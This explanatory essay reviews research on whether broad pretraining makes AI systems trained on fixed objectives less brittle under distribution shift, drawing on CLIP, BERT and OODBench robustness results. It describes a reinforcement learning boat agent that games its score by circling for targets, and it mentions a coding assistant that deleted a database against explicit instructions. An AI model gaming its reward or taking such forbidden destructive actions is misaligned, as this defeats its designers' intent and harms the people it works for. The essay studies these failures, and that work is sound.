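# Has large-scale pretraining made AI systems with fixed objectives less brittle?

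## What fixed-objective brittleness is and what pretraining might change

Machine-learning systems learn by optimisation, in which a training algorithm adjusts a system's parameters to raise or lower a number that designers have chosen to measure how well it is doing. Practitioners call the number a loss when lower is better, and a reward when the system earns it by acting. A fixed objective is a loss or reward function that designers set before training and do not change during it. Nearly all AI systems in use today are trained this way.

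Researchers have long worried that AI systems with fixed objectives are brittle, meaning that they lose much of their performance, or stop behaving as intended, when conditions differ from those in training. Much of the early evidence came from systems trained on one game or one set of labelled photographs. Developers now usually start from models already trained on very broad data, much of it from the web, and these models handle many changes of input far better than earlier ones did. Researchers disagree about whether this makes brittleness less of a concern or whether the failures now just occur in other situations.

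An early example of the worry comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would describe its aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward) trained to maximise that score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

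Circling was the better solution to the problem as the score defined it, so the agent had not malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a side effect of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which behaviour is optimal unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that they work like altitude. The agent gains reward on the way up and loses the same amount on the way down, so a full circle gives no net reward. The targets in CoastRunners were not potential-based, because they gave points on every lap.

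OpenAI drew the general lesson that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want and fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". A proxy here is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the designers' real goal.

### Three routes to failure

A fixed objective can go wrong under distribution shift, when the data a model encounters in use differs from its training data. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She trains a classifier to recognise the terrain types she expects and bases the reward on its output. In use, the robot encounters lava. The classifier's training data contained nothing like lava, so it returns a meaningless label. The resulting reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into the lava.

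Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where performance on the true goal stops improving and starts to fall. It can happen without any change in the surroundings. The lagoon was in the game from the beginning, and a less capable agent would probably have picked up its points while still making its way along the course. A more thorough search for points was enough to make the score a poor measure of racing.

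*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the expected value of one never lowers the expected value of the other. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (all rules for choosing actions, including those that choose partly at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy alike. So for any informative proxy that differs from the true goal, some policy exploits the difference. However, other unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite. The theorem also doesn't indicate how hard a system must optimise before it reaches an exploiting policy, which only experiments can determine.

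The third route is a learned proxy that agrees with the goal only in training. The objective may be right on every training example, but the system learns the wrong thing from those examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a common explanation for the mistakes of image classifiers: deep networks are very good at finding patterns that hold across their training data, but many of those patterns are spurious and fail on other data.

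A second gridworld in *Inverse Reward Design* has the same structure. Two sensors agree throughout training about which cells contain the target, but in a new map one sensor registers some cells as grass while the other registers them as the target. A robot whose reward relies on the wrong sensor travels efficiently to the wrong cells. In that experiment the proxy is part of the designer's reward, but a neural network can learn one during training without anyone choosing it. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Competence distinguishes these cases from that of a classifier that misclassifies lava and so performs badly at everything that depends on recognising lava. The robot with the wrong sensor still plans and steers well.

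In practice the routes overlap. A learned proxy causes harm only when conditions change, and a strong optimiser can cause distribution shift itself by steering into states that were never visited in training. The routes are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, more varied training data is an obvious thing to try against unfamiliar inputs, but it is much less clear why it would stop a boat from circling.

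### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting brittleness from fixed objectives comes down to four premises:

1. The objective is a proxy for what the designers want.
2. The designers check its agreement with their goal only under training conditions.
3. Deployment, or strong optimisation, takes the system outside those conditions.
4. Nothing in training corrects the divergence between proxy and goal out there.

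If all four hold, good behaviour in training is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a system can keep scoring well on its objective while doing worse at what its designers intended.

*Inverse Reward Design* contains all of these steps, and its mathematics makes premise 4 easy to see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the reward for a trajectory ξ (one complete path of the robot) as

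r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) is a list of features of the path and w is a list of weights. Suppose that the features simply count cells of target, grass, dirt and lava. No training map contains lava, so the lava count is zero on every path, and the lava weight multiplies zero whatever its value. A weight of 0 and a weight of −1,000 give the same rewards, the same behaviour and the same test results on every training map. They come apart on the first map with lava in it, where one robot drives through and the other goes round. No amount of further training on the old maps would help the engineer to choose between them.

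Their own remedy was to stop treating the objective as fixed. They treat the reward that the engineer wrote down, w̃, as evidence about the reward she had in mind, w*. The model assumes that she is likely to write a given w̃ to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation runs over the paths that a robot optimising w̃ would take in M̃, and β expresses how skilled a reward designer she is. Running this backwards with Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution over what she might have meant. Since lava never affected behaviour in training, the distribution leaves the lava weight wide open, and a robot that plans cautiously under that uncertainty avoids the lava.

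Pretraining takes the other way out. It keeps the objective fixed and changes the data.

The argument's premises establish that proxy and goal *can* diverge outside training, but not how far or how often they do. Premises 3 and 4 are matters of degree. A deployed system may stray a little or a lot from its training conditions, and what it learned may carry over well or badly to conditions that training didn't cover. The lava robot has no relevant knowledge, but a system trained on thousands of descriptions and pictures of lava might treat it as a hazard even if its reward had no lava term.

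### What pretraining and post-training are

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Pretraining is the initial training on broad data. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower dataset or objective, for example on labelled X-rays. For language models, post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes the model's behaviour, including reinforcement learning.

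CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned by matching images to captions. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover many visual concepts, they searched with 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. The model trains on batches of N pairs. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. The loss falls as these lists become more similar for the N true pairs and less similar for the N² − N false pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

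The finished model can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of the task. A user writes a short description for each category, such as "an image of a lion", and the model picks the description that best fits the picture. Radford and colleagues call caption matching a "proxy task", meaning that it is a way to train the model and not the goal itself. They chose it because it taught the model useful things about images with less computation than predicting each caption word for word.

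Language models pretrain on a different task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The more probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the lower the loss. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the amount of text as hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, code repositories, web pages and archives, and stresses that the task involves no notion of a question, an answer or a user.

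After pretraining, a model continues text, and post-training then trains it to answer people. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose between outputs, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining data.

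So both stages still use fixed objectives. The pretraining loss stays the same throughout. A reward model may go through several versions over a product's life, but within a training run the language model typically optimises one frozen version. The reward model is a proxy for the annotators' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what people want. Premise 1 holds for a modern chatbot as much as for the boat. The difference is that the chatbot is trained on broader data, and the question is whether that breadth makes a fixed objective safer to optimise.

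Pretraining might reduce brittleness because broad data widens the conditions under which a model trains, so fewer situations in use fall outside them. This bears on premise 3. Broad data may also supply the correction that is missing under premise 4. If a narrow dataset shows bananas only as ripe fruit on kitchen tables, a network can rely on the table to recognize them. A web-scale dataset also shows bananas in sketches, in cartoons and on trees, where the table doesn't help. Radford and colleagues add that in zero-shot use, a model should not be able to exploit patterns found only in a particular dataset, because it never trained on that dataset. They caution that it can still exploit spurious patterns common to its pretraining data and the test data.

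The idea is older than web-scale models. One remedy OpenAI suggested after the boat race was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them, since most racing games reward finishing. But OpenAI warned in the same post that this inference could also go wrong. An agent trained on games where leaving the road carries little penalty might treat it as a minor matter in a setting where the stakes are much higher. Bommasani and colleagues were also cautious about pretraining itself. They accepted that it improves robustness across a wide variety of shifts but denied that it was a "panacea", expecting spurious correlations and extrapolation across time to remain problems.

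None of these considerations affects premise 1, and it is hard to see how they would affect the part of premise 3 about strong optimisation. A broadly trained model may better understand what its designers want and still be rewarded for something else.

### What "less severe" can mean

The claim that pretraining has made brittleness less severe could mean that failures are rarer, that performance drops less when conditions change, or that each failure does less harm. A system can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another, and people on different sides of the dispute sometimes have different measures in mind.

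Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure all of them separately for AI agents, which here means language models that carry out tasks with software tools. For frequency, they count the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations. For the size of the drop, they divide accuracy under altered conditions (reordered data fields, say, or reworded instructions) by accuracy under normal ones. For harm, they look only at the tasks with violations and weight each by its gravity: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high. Frequency and harm then combine into a safety score,

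safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation].

The parts need separate reporting because agents with very different failures can get the same score. An agent that commits a low-severity violation, such as sorting a list wrongly, in 10% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that commits a high-severity violation, such as deleting a database, in 2.5% of its tasks also scores 1 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.975. A commercial coding assistant did delete a database in 2025, against explicit instructions. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare catastrophes.

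Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks showed that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This is a reason not to infer robustness from general progress, although the tests covered ordinary variation and incidental faults, not deliberate attacks or whether an agent pursues the right goal. Consistent with this, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that, for current systems generally, available techniques reduce failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

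Greater capability can also make a system less brittle in one sense but more brittle in another. People give more consequential work to a system that seldom fails, so its failures may become both rarer and more harmful.

### Effective robustness

Most of the evidence on pretrained image models concerns how much performance drops under distribution shift. Much of it uses a measure called effective robustness, which accounts for the fact that a model can do better on unfamiliar data merely because it is better at the task overall. It does not measure overoptimisation or how much harm a mistake does.

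*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy falls by 14 points and the first model's by only 5. Taori and colleagues want a measure by which the first model is more robust.

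They worked with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories that long served as the standard benchmark for image recognition. When they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models with accuracy on the standard test along one axis and accuracy on a shifted test along the other, the models fell almost exactly on a line. Standard accuracy therefore predicts shifted accuracy, and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond the prediction:

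ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_reference(f)).

Here f is the model, acc_reference is its accuracy on the reference test set, acc_shifted is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β is the prediction from the line. An ordinary model has ρ close to zero.

The line is straight only when accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). This scale stretches both ends of the range because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a point is harder to gain near the top than in the middle. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fitted the line to the accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected. They used the average over five shifted test sets: new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, artistic renditions, sketches, everyday objects in varied scenes, and photographs selected because an older network had misclassified them. The fitted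 line had a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99.

Take a model that scores 76% on ImageNet (the match with the slope is a coincidence). The prediction takes three steps:

- logit(0.76) = ln(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.15
- 0.76 × 1.15 − 1.49 ≈ −0.61
- converting back, 1 / (1 + e^0.61) ≈ 0.35

An ordinary model that scores 76% on ImageNet should score about 35% on the shifted sets. If another model with the same ImageNet score gets 60% on them, its effective robustness is 60 − 35 = 25 percentage points.

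Real models occupy both positions. Crabbé and colleagues trained one image network on ImageNet alone. It scored 75% there and 35% on the shifted sets, within about a point of the line. The larger version of CoCa, which was pretrained on images and captions much as CLIP was, scored 76% on ImageNet zero-shot. Its effective robustness was 34 points, which puts it at roughly 69% on the shifted sets.

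A model with a high ρ is not necessarily useful, since a change to training could raise ρ while lowering accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with the change minus that of the same model without it. They found that networks trained to resist tiny malicious alterations of their input had on average 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test built from neighbouring video frames, but for one standard architecture this training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average.

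Some researchers divide shifted accuracy by reference accuracy. The hypothetical model above keeps 60/76, or 79%, of its accuracy, compared with 46% for an ordinary model on the line. Crabbé and colleagues report both measures and find that they lead to similar conclusions about CLIP.

Both also depend on the choice of reference data. The line comes from models trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet as the reference test, so it measures how far accuracy falls outside the data those models trained on, which is not the data CLIP trained on. Crabbé and colleagues note that when Shi and colleagues (2023) added a second reference set, drawn from a large collection of captioned web photographs, none of the models they examined, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest.

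## Comparisons of pretrained and narrowly trained models on shifted data

Before CLIP, the most reliable way to make an image classifier more accurate on unfamiliar photographs was to improve its accuracy on photographs like those it was trained on. Taori and colleagues showed this by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, a comparison about 100 times larger than earlier ones. They separated synthetic shifts, which researchers produce by altering existing images (for example, by adding noise or simulated fog), from natural shifts, which come from unaltered photographs gathered in a different way.

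One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a test set that another team collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), and nearly as well on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes (r² = 0.95). Every standard model lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, although people classify its images about as well as the original ones. The comparison included 86 models that used techniques meant to improve robustness, but most of these techniques did not help with natural shifts. Robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

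More training data was the main exception. Among the most accurate models, a network trained on 11,000 image categories instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 percentage points above the line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it. But the benefit was inconsistent. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one scored 1.1 points above the line and the other 0.23 points below it. Taori and colleagues expected diminishing returns from larger datasets and thought further progress would probably need new algorithms.

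Miller and colleagues (2021) tested the linear trend on a broader range of cases in *Accuracy on the Line*. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, summarise that work as confirming the trend. They also note that it fails for some image corruptions and some real-world shifts, and that models with higher ordinary accuracy occasionally do worse on shifted data.

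### CLIP on the same test sets

CLIP was the first widely noticed model to fall far from the line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on shifted data. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that introduced the model, compares it with ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer network trained on ImageNet's own labels. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, with CLIP used zero-shot. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 fell about 12 points, to 64.3%, while CLIP fell about 6, to 70.1%. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons, ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%.

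Radford and colleagues report these zero-shot scores for CLIP:

| Test set | Contents | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the standard test photographs | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, same procedure | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | artistic renditions | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet | everyday objects in varied scenes | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that an older network misclassified | 77.2% |

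CLIP averages about 74% over the five shifted sets. Crabbé and colleagues fitted a line that puts an ordinary model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy at about 35%, so CLIP's effective robustness is close to 40 points. Even on the datasets most similar to ImageNet, CLIP gained almost 6 points over ResNet-101, while the extra-data models in the earlier comparison had gained one or two.

ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and ObjectNet shares only 113 of them. Fewer categories make the task easier, so scores on these datasets aren't directly comparable with ImageNet scores. CLIP's scores therefore don't show that ImageNet-A's images are easier for it to classify than ImageNet's.

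The selection of photographs in ImageNet-A also favours CLIP. The set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on the set, and that scores rise steeply for more accurate models. ResNet-101 was trained on the same data as ResNet-50 and is likely to share many of its mistakes, and CLIP was not used in the selection. The selection may therefore explain some of CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and the sketches don't have this problem.

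Radford and colleagues themselves reported a failure that fits poorly with a general gain in robustness. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that much simpler programs read almost perfectly. They concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". If CLIP does well on sketches because its training images included many of them, it should do poorly on kinds of images that were rare on the web, which may include digits like MNIST's.

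*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) advises taking CLIP's robustness results "with a grain of salt" because OpenAI has not released the training data. Outsiders can't directly check how far the test images overlap with those CLIP trained on, so they have to rely on OpenAI's own analysis.

### Language models

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues made the corresponding comparison for text in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), a year before CLIP. Using seven datasets, they trained models on one part or source and tested them on another. For example, they trained models on short film reviews by experts and tested them on long ones by the public. Other tests switched from one restaurant cuisine to another, from CNN articles to Daily Mail articles, or from transcribed telephone calls to letters.

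The thirteen models fell into two broad groups. The older ones either counted words without regard to order (a "bag of words") or represented each word as a list of numbers and fed these into a small network, such as an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. The newer ones were pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They included BERT, in base and large sizes, and RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more text. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned these transformers on each task.

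The difference is clear on film reviews because the models start at similar levels. When trained and tested on long public reviews, one LSTM scored 89.9% and BERT Base 91.8%. When tested on short expert reviews instead, the LSTM fell to 63.7%, while BERT Base fell only to 87.6%. RoBERTa went from 94.3% to 91.0%. In a second task, models rated how similar two sentences were and were scored on how well their ratings correlated with human ones (times 100). When the sentences came from video captions instead of image captions, the same kind of LSTM fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa stayed at 94.

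The pretrained models had almost no advantage when the shift was mild. Classifiers trained on reviews of American restaurants did nearly as well on reviews of Chinese restaurants, and one of the older networks lost 1.0 point while RoBERTa lost 2.2. Large shifts still hurt the pretrained models' performance. BERT Large lost 24.7 points of correlation when the sentences changed from headlines to paraphrases of news text, and BERT Base did poorly on music reviews after training on reviews of baby clothing.

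Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On the same shift from headlines to news paraphrases, BERT Base lost 17.1 points, less than BERT Large. RoBERTa was generally more robust than BERT Large, and Hendrycks and colleagues name its larger body of pretraining text as one of the biggest differences between the two. They took this as evidence that larger and more diverse data can help, but doubted that quantity fully explained the result. The GloVe word representations used in some of the fragile older models came from about 840 billion tokens of text, far more than the roughly 3 billion used to pretrain BERT.

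Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence drops when it receives the wrong kind of input. A system that detects unfamiliar inputs can hand them to a person, which the engineer's robot in the previous section could not do with lava. The researchers gave film-review classifiers texts that were not film reviews, set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of them, and measured the share of genuine film reviews that were wrongly flagged. This false alarm rate averaged 88% for the bag-of-words model, 31% for BERT Large and 43% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was therefore not the best at detecting foreign input, although it best kept its accuracy under shift.

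Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion with ten models of the same kinds. They flipped a share of the training labels, so that some positive film reviews counted as negative, and tested the models on ordinary reviews. They measured how much label noise it took to lower accuracy by one point. LSTMs tolerated the most noise, and pretrained transformers tolerated much less.

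The result is weaker than it looks because the summary by type of model uses different transformers for clean and flipped labels. According to the detailed results, its 94.25% for clean labels is the average of BERT Large and RoBERTa, while its 80.39% with 30% of labels flipped is the score of BERT Base alone. That score is below the LSTMs' 82.93%, but BERT Large scored 87.97% and RoBERTa 88.65% with the same share of labels flipped, the highest of all ten models.

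Part of the finding still holds, since the two larger pretrained transformers lost about 6 points at that noise level and the LSTMs lost 3 to 4, though several of the other older models lost more than the transformers. The measure Mishra and colleagues used also favours models that start with lower accuracy. The model it ranked first, which added up word representations, scored about 80.5% to 81% with or without the noise, and its clean score was the lowest of the ten.

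Flipped labels also differ from shifted inputs because they make the objective itself wrong. A wrong objective is premise 1 of the argument for brittleness, and broad pretraining was never an obvious remedy for it.

### The choice of reference set

CLIP and similar models were not trained on ImageNet, the usual reference set for measuring effective robustness. Shi and colleagues found that changing the reference set can change how the models rank.

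A model can look more robust when the reference test is drawn from data it didn't train on. Suppose one model trained on ImageNet and another on captioned web images, and both score 58% on a shifted test. The ImageNet model scores 70% on an ImageNet test and 50% on a test drawn from the web images, while the web model scores 50% and 70%. With the ImageNet test as the reference, the web model looks more robust, because its score rises from 50% to 58% on the shifted test while the ImageNet model's falls from 70% to 58%. With the web test as the reference, the ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason.

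Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the ImageNet models. The researchers also made a labelled YFCC test set by automatically matching captions to ImageNet's category names and holding those images out. At a given accuracy on this set, the ImageNet models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the YFCC models.

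Their remedy was to use both references at once. A line predicts shifted accuracy from one number, and a plane predicts it from two:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(accuracy on reference 1) + w₂ · logit(accuracy on reference 2) + b.

They estimated w₁, w₂ and b from many models, including some trained on different mixtures of the two datasets. Effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. If the references carried equal weight, the two models in the invented example would have the same predicted accuracy, and neither would count as more robust.

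The first demonstration compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten categories, using a newer test set called CIFAR-10.2. With CIFAR-10 as the only reference, the ImageNet models had on average 3.91 points of effective robustness. With both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as references, the average fell to 0.56. Most of the apparent advantage had come from judging the ImageNet models by a reference that did not match their training.

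The same happened with web-trained models on four shifted ImageNet sets. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A because its images were selected in an unusual way. The average fell from 2.59 points to 0.77 for models trained on YFCC, and from 5.96 to zero for models trained on LAION, another set of captioned web images. The plane also fitted much better than the line. On artistic renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained about 22% of the variation among ImageNet and LAION models, while the two accuracies together explained 98%.

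Shi and colleagues also tested models that others had trained and that were not used to fit the plane. For larger CLIP-style models trained on LAION, the advantage averaged 22.59 points by the old measure and 1.30 by the new one, but on artistic renditions it was still 7.49 points by the new measure.

### Whether this refutes the gain

These calculations don't change how many pictures a model gets right. CLIP recognises more than twice as many of the artistic renditions as ResNet-101, so it is still the better choice for a photograph classifier that will sometimes be used on drawings.

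Shi and colleagues cast doubt on a stronger claim, that web-trained models generalise unusually well beyond their training data. If accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and accuracy on held-out web images together predict accuracy on sketches, the result can be explained without assuming that web training makes models better at extrapolating. The training data may just have included more kinds of images. That would weaken premise 3 of the argument for brittleness but not affect premise 4, because the models may still do no better than their predecessors on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

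The plane doesn't settle this, however, because the weight on web accuracy is estimated partly from the web-trained models. The web-accuracy term can therefore absorb some of whatever web training contributes, including a real gain in robustness. Also, if the held-out web images include drawings, a model's score on them already partly measures how well it handles drawings, and controlling for that score removes some of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, but acknowledge that they haven't examined how differences between the references affect the result.

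Crabbé and colleagues read the same literature and kept ImageNet as their reference because most zero-shot CLIP models are "without doubt significantly more robust" to shifts away from ImageNet. Their position concerns shifts from one named dataset to another, while Shi and colleagues ask how well a model performs outside its own training data, so the two are compatible. The old argument for brittleness concerns the second question, so CLIP's scores weaken that argument less than the ImageNet comparison alone would suggest. Wider coverage in the training data still reduces the failures users encounter, though.

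### Newer multimodal models

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that take both images and text, including GPT-4o and a version of Google's Gemini. All are at least a generation behind leading companies' current systems. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items on whether an image of an everyday or street scene contains a given kind of object. Lin and colleagues put every question in both positive and negative form to avoid rewarding a habit of answering yes.

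Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, rated how well each image matched the name of an object in it. A pair counted as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, if the match was very weak or if another object's name matched better. Pairs that only one model flagged became the simple OOD set, and pairs that both flagged became the hard one. The objects in these pairs were not collected for being exotic, but they tend to be peripheral to the scene or unusual in form. Random guessing scores 50%.

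| Model | In-distribution | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79% | 64.54% | 63.22% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.14% | 64.36% | 61.14% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.81% | 63.03% | 60.68% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.93% | 69.56% | 59.05% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.67% | 73.01% | 66.77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |
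| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |

Every model scored more than 20 points lower on the hard items than on the in-distribution ones, and the two commercial models did no better than several small open ones. In many of the errors, a model failed to notice an object. LLaVA-NeXT's recall fell from 84% to 41%, which Lin and colleagues consider especially worrying for uses such as driving.

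Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard items from 63.54% to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items from 91.95% to 78.13%. These results don't show whether models trained specifically to reason would respond differently.

Part of the drop comes from how the items were selected, as with ImageNet-A. OODBench chose its items using CLIP and another model pretrained on images and text, and some of the tested systems use a version of CLIP to process images, so they would tend to fail on the same items. Lin and colleagues tried other models as filters and found that the accuracy of four tested systems changed by at most about 2 points, but those models had also learned to match images with text. OODBench shows that pretraining left weak spots in these systems, but it has no narrowly trained model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much accuracy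 an older classifier would have lost on the same items.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Anyone can inspect ImageNet and see that it consists mainly of photographs, so a test made of sketches is plainly unfamiliar to a model trained on it. When a model is trained on undisclosed web data, nobody outside the company can judge whether a test is unfamiliar, and the test set's name doesn't settle the question. CLIP, for example, may have been trained on images similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch.

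Searching the training data for copies of the test images doesn't rule out domain contamination, the presence in training data of a style or domain that a test treats as unseen. A training set with none of the test sketches may still contain many other sketches of the same animals. Shi and colleagues cite Radford and colleagues as finding direct overlap unlikely, but concede that their own shifted sets may be more familiar to web-trained models than to standard classifiers. Their two-reference method also requires knowing what every model trained on, so it doesn't directly apply to models with private training data, such as the original CLIP.

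A second difficulty, according to Lin and colleagues, is that a model trained on free text has no fixed list of categories. Older research often made a test out-of-distribution (OOD) by including categories absent from the training labels, but for a model without such a list, it is unclear which categories are new. Lin and colleagues therefore define OOD by how well a model is likely to have learned a concept in a given form. A bus in the centre of a street scene would count as familiar, but the same kind of bus half visible at the edge of a kitchen photograph might not.

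For open models, they estimate how much their data overlap with the models' training data. For closed models, they treat a drop in accuracy similar to that of the open models as evidence that the data are out of distribution. This is a reasonable way to find hard inputs, but it makes it difficult to test whether large-scale pretraining has made models less brittle, because a closed model that handled unfamiliar inputs well would appear to have seen them before.

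A model may score well on a shifted test because it generalises or because its training data included similar images. It may score poorly because the images are unfamiliar or because they are hard to see. Testing it on images made after its training ended would rule out copies in the training data, but not earlier images in the same style.

### Differences that occur together

Even with full access to the training data, comparisons of existing models would not show what caused the gain. CLIP and ResNet-101 have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ in most other ways. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, while ResNet-101 learned to predict category labels for 1.28 million images. The CLIP model in the comparison is also a transformer, unlike ResNet-101, and never trained on ImageNet's labels. Effective robustness adjusts for accuracy but not for these other differences.

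The language comparison has the same weakness. BERT learned from whole passages, while an LSTM uses separate word representations, but the two also differ in architecture, size and pretraining task. RoBERTa and BERT Large are a closer match, but they differ in more than the quantity of text, and more text is usually also more varied.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that CLIP-style models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Captions were CLIP's obvious novelty, so the result shows that guessing the source of a model's robustness from its most conspicuous difference can mislead.

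## Experiments that change the training data to find where robustness comes from

Researchers can separate the many differences between CLIP and its predecessors by training new models and changing one thing at a time. Fang and colleagues did this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness:

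- the size of the training set
- the training distribution, meaning which kinds of images the set contains and in what proportions
- language supervision, meaning that the model learns from captions instead of category labels
- the written prompts that describe the categories at test time
- the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones

They relied on earlier work for the effect of dataset size. Taori et al. and Miller et al. had trained models on random subsets of a dataset and found that accuracy fell while effective robustness stayed the same. Adding more images of the same kinds moves a model along its line, towards higher accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test, but doesn't lift it above the line.

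### Captions, prompts and the loss

To test language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed images that had both category labels and natural text. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but the standard release leaves out what users wrote about their pictures. Using web addresses listed in an older release, they recovered titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, 94% of the images have text that includes the name of their category.

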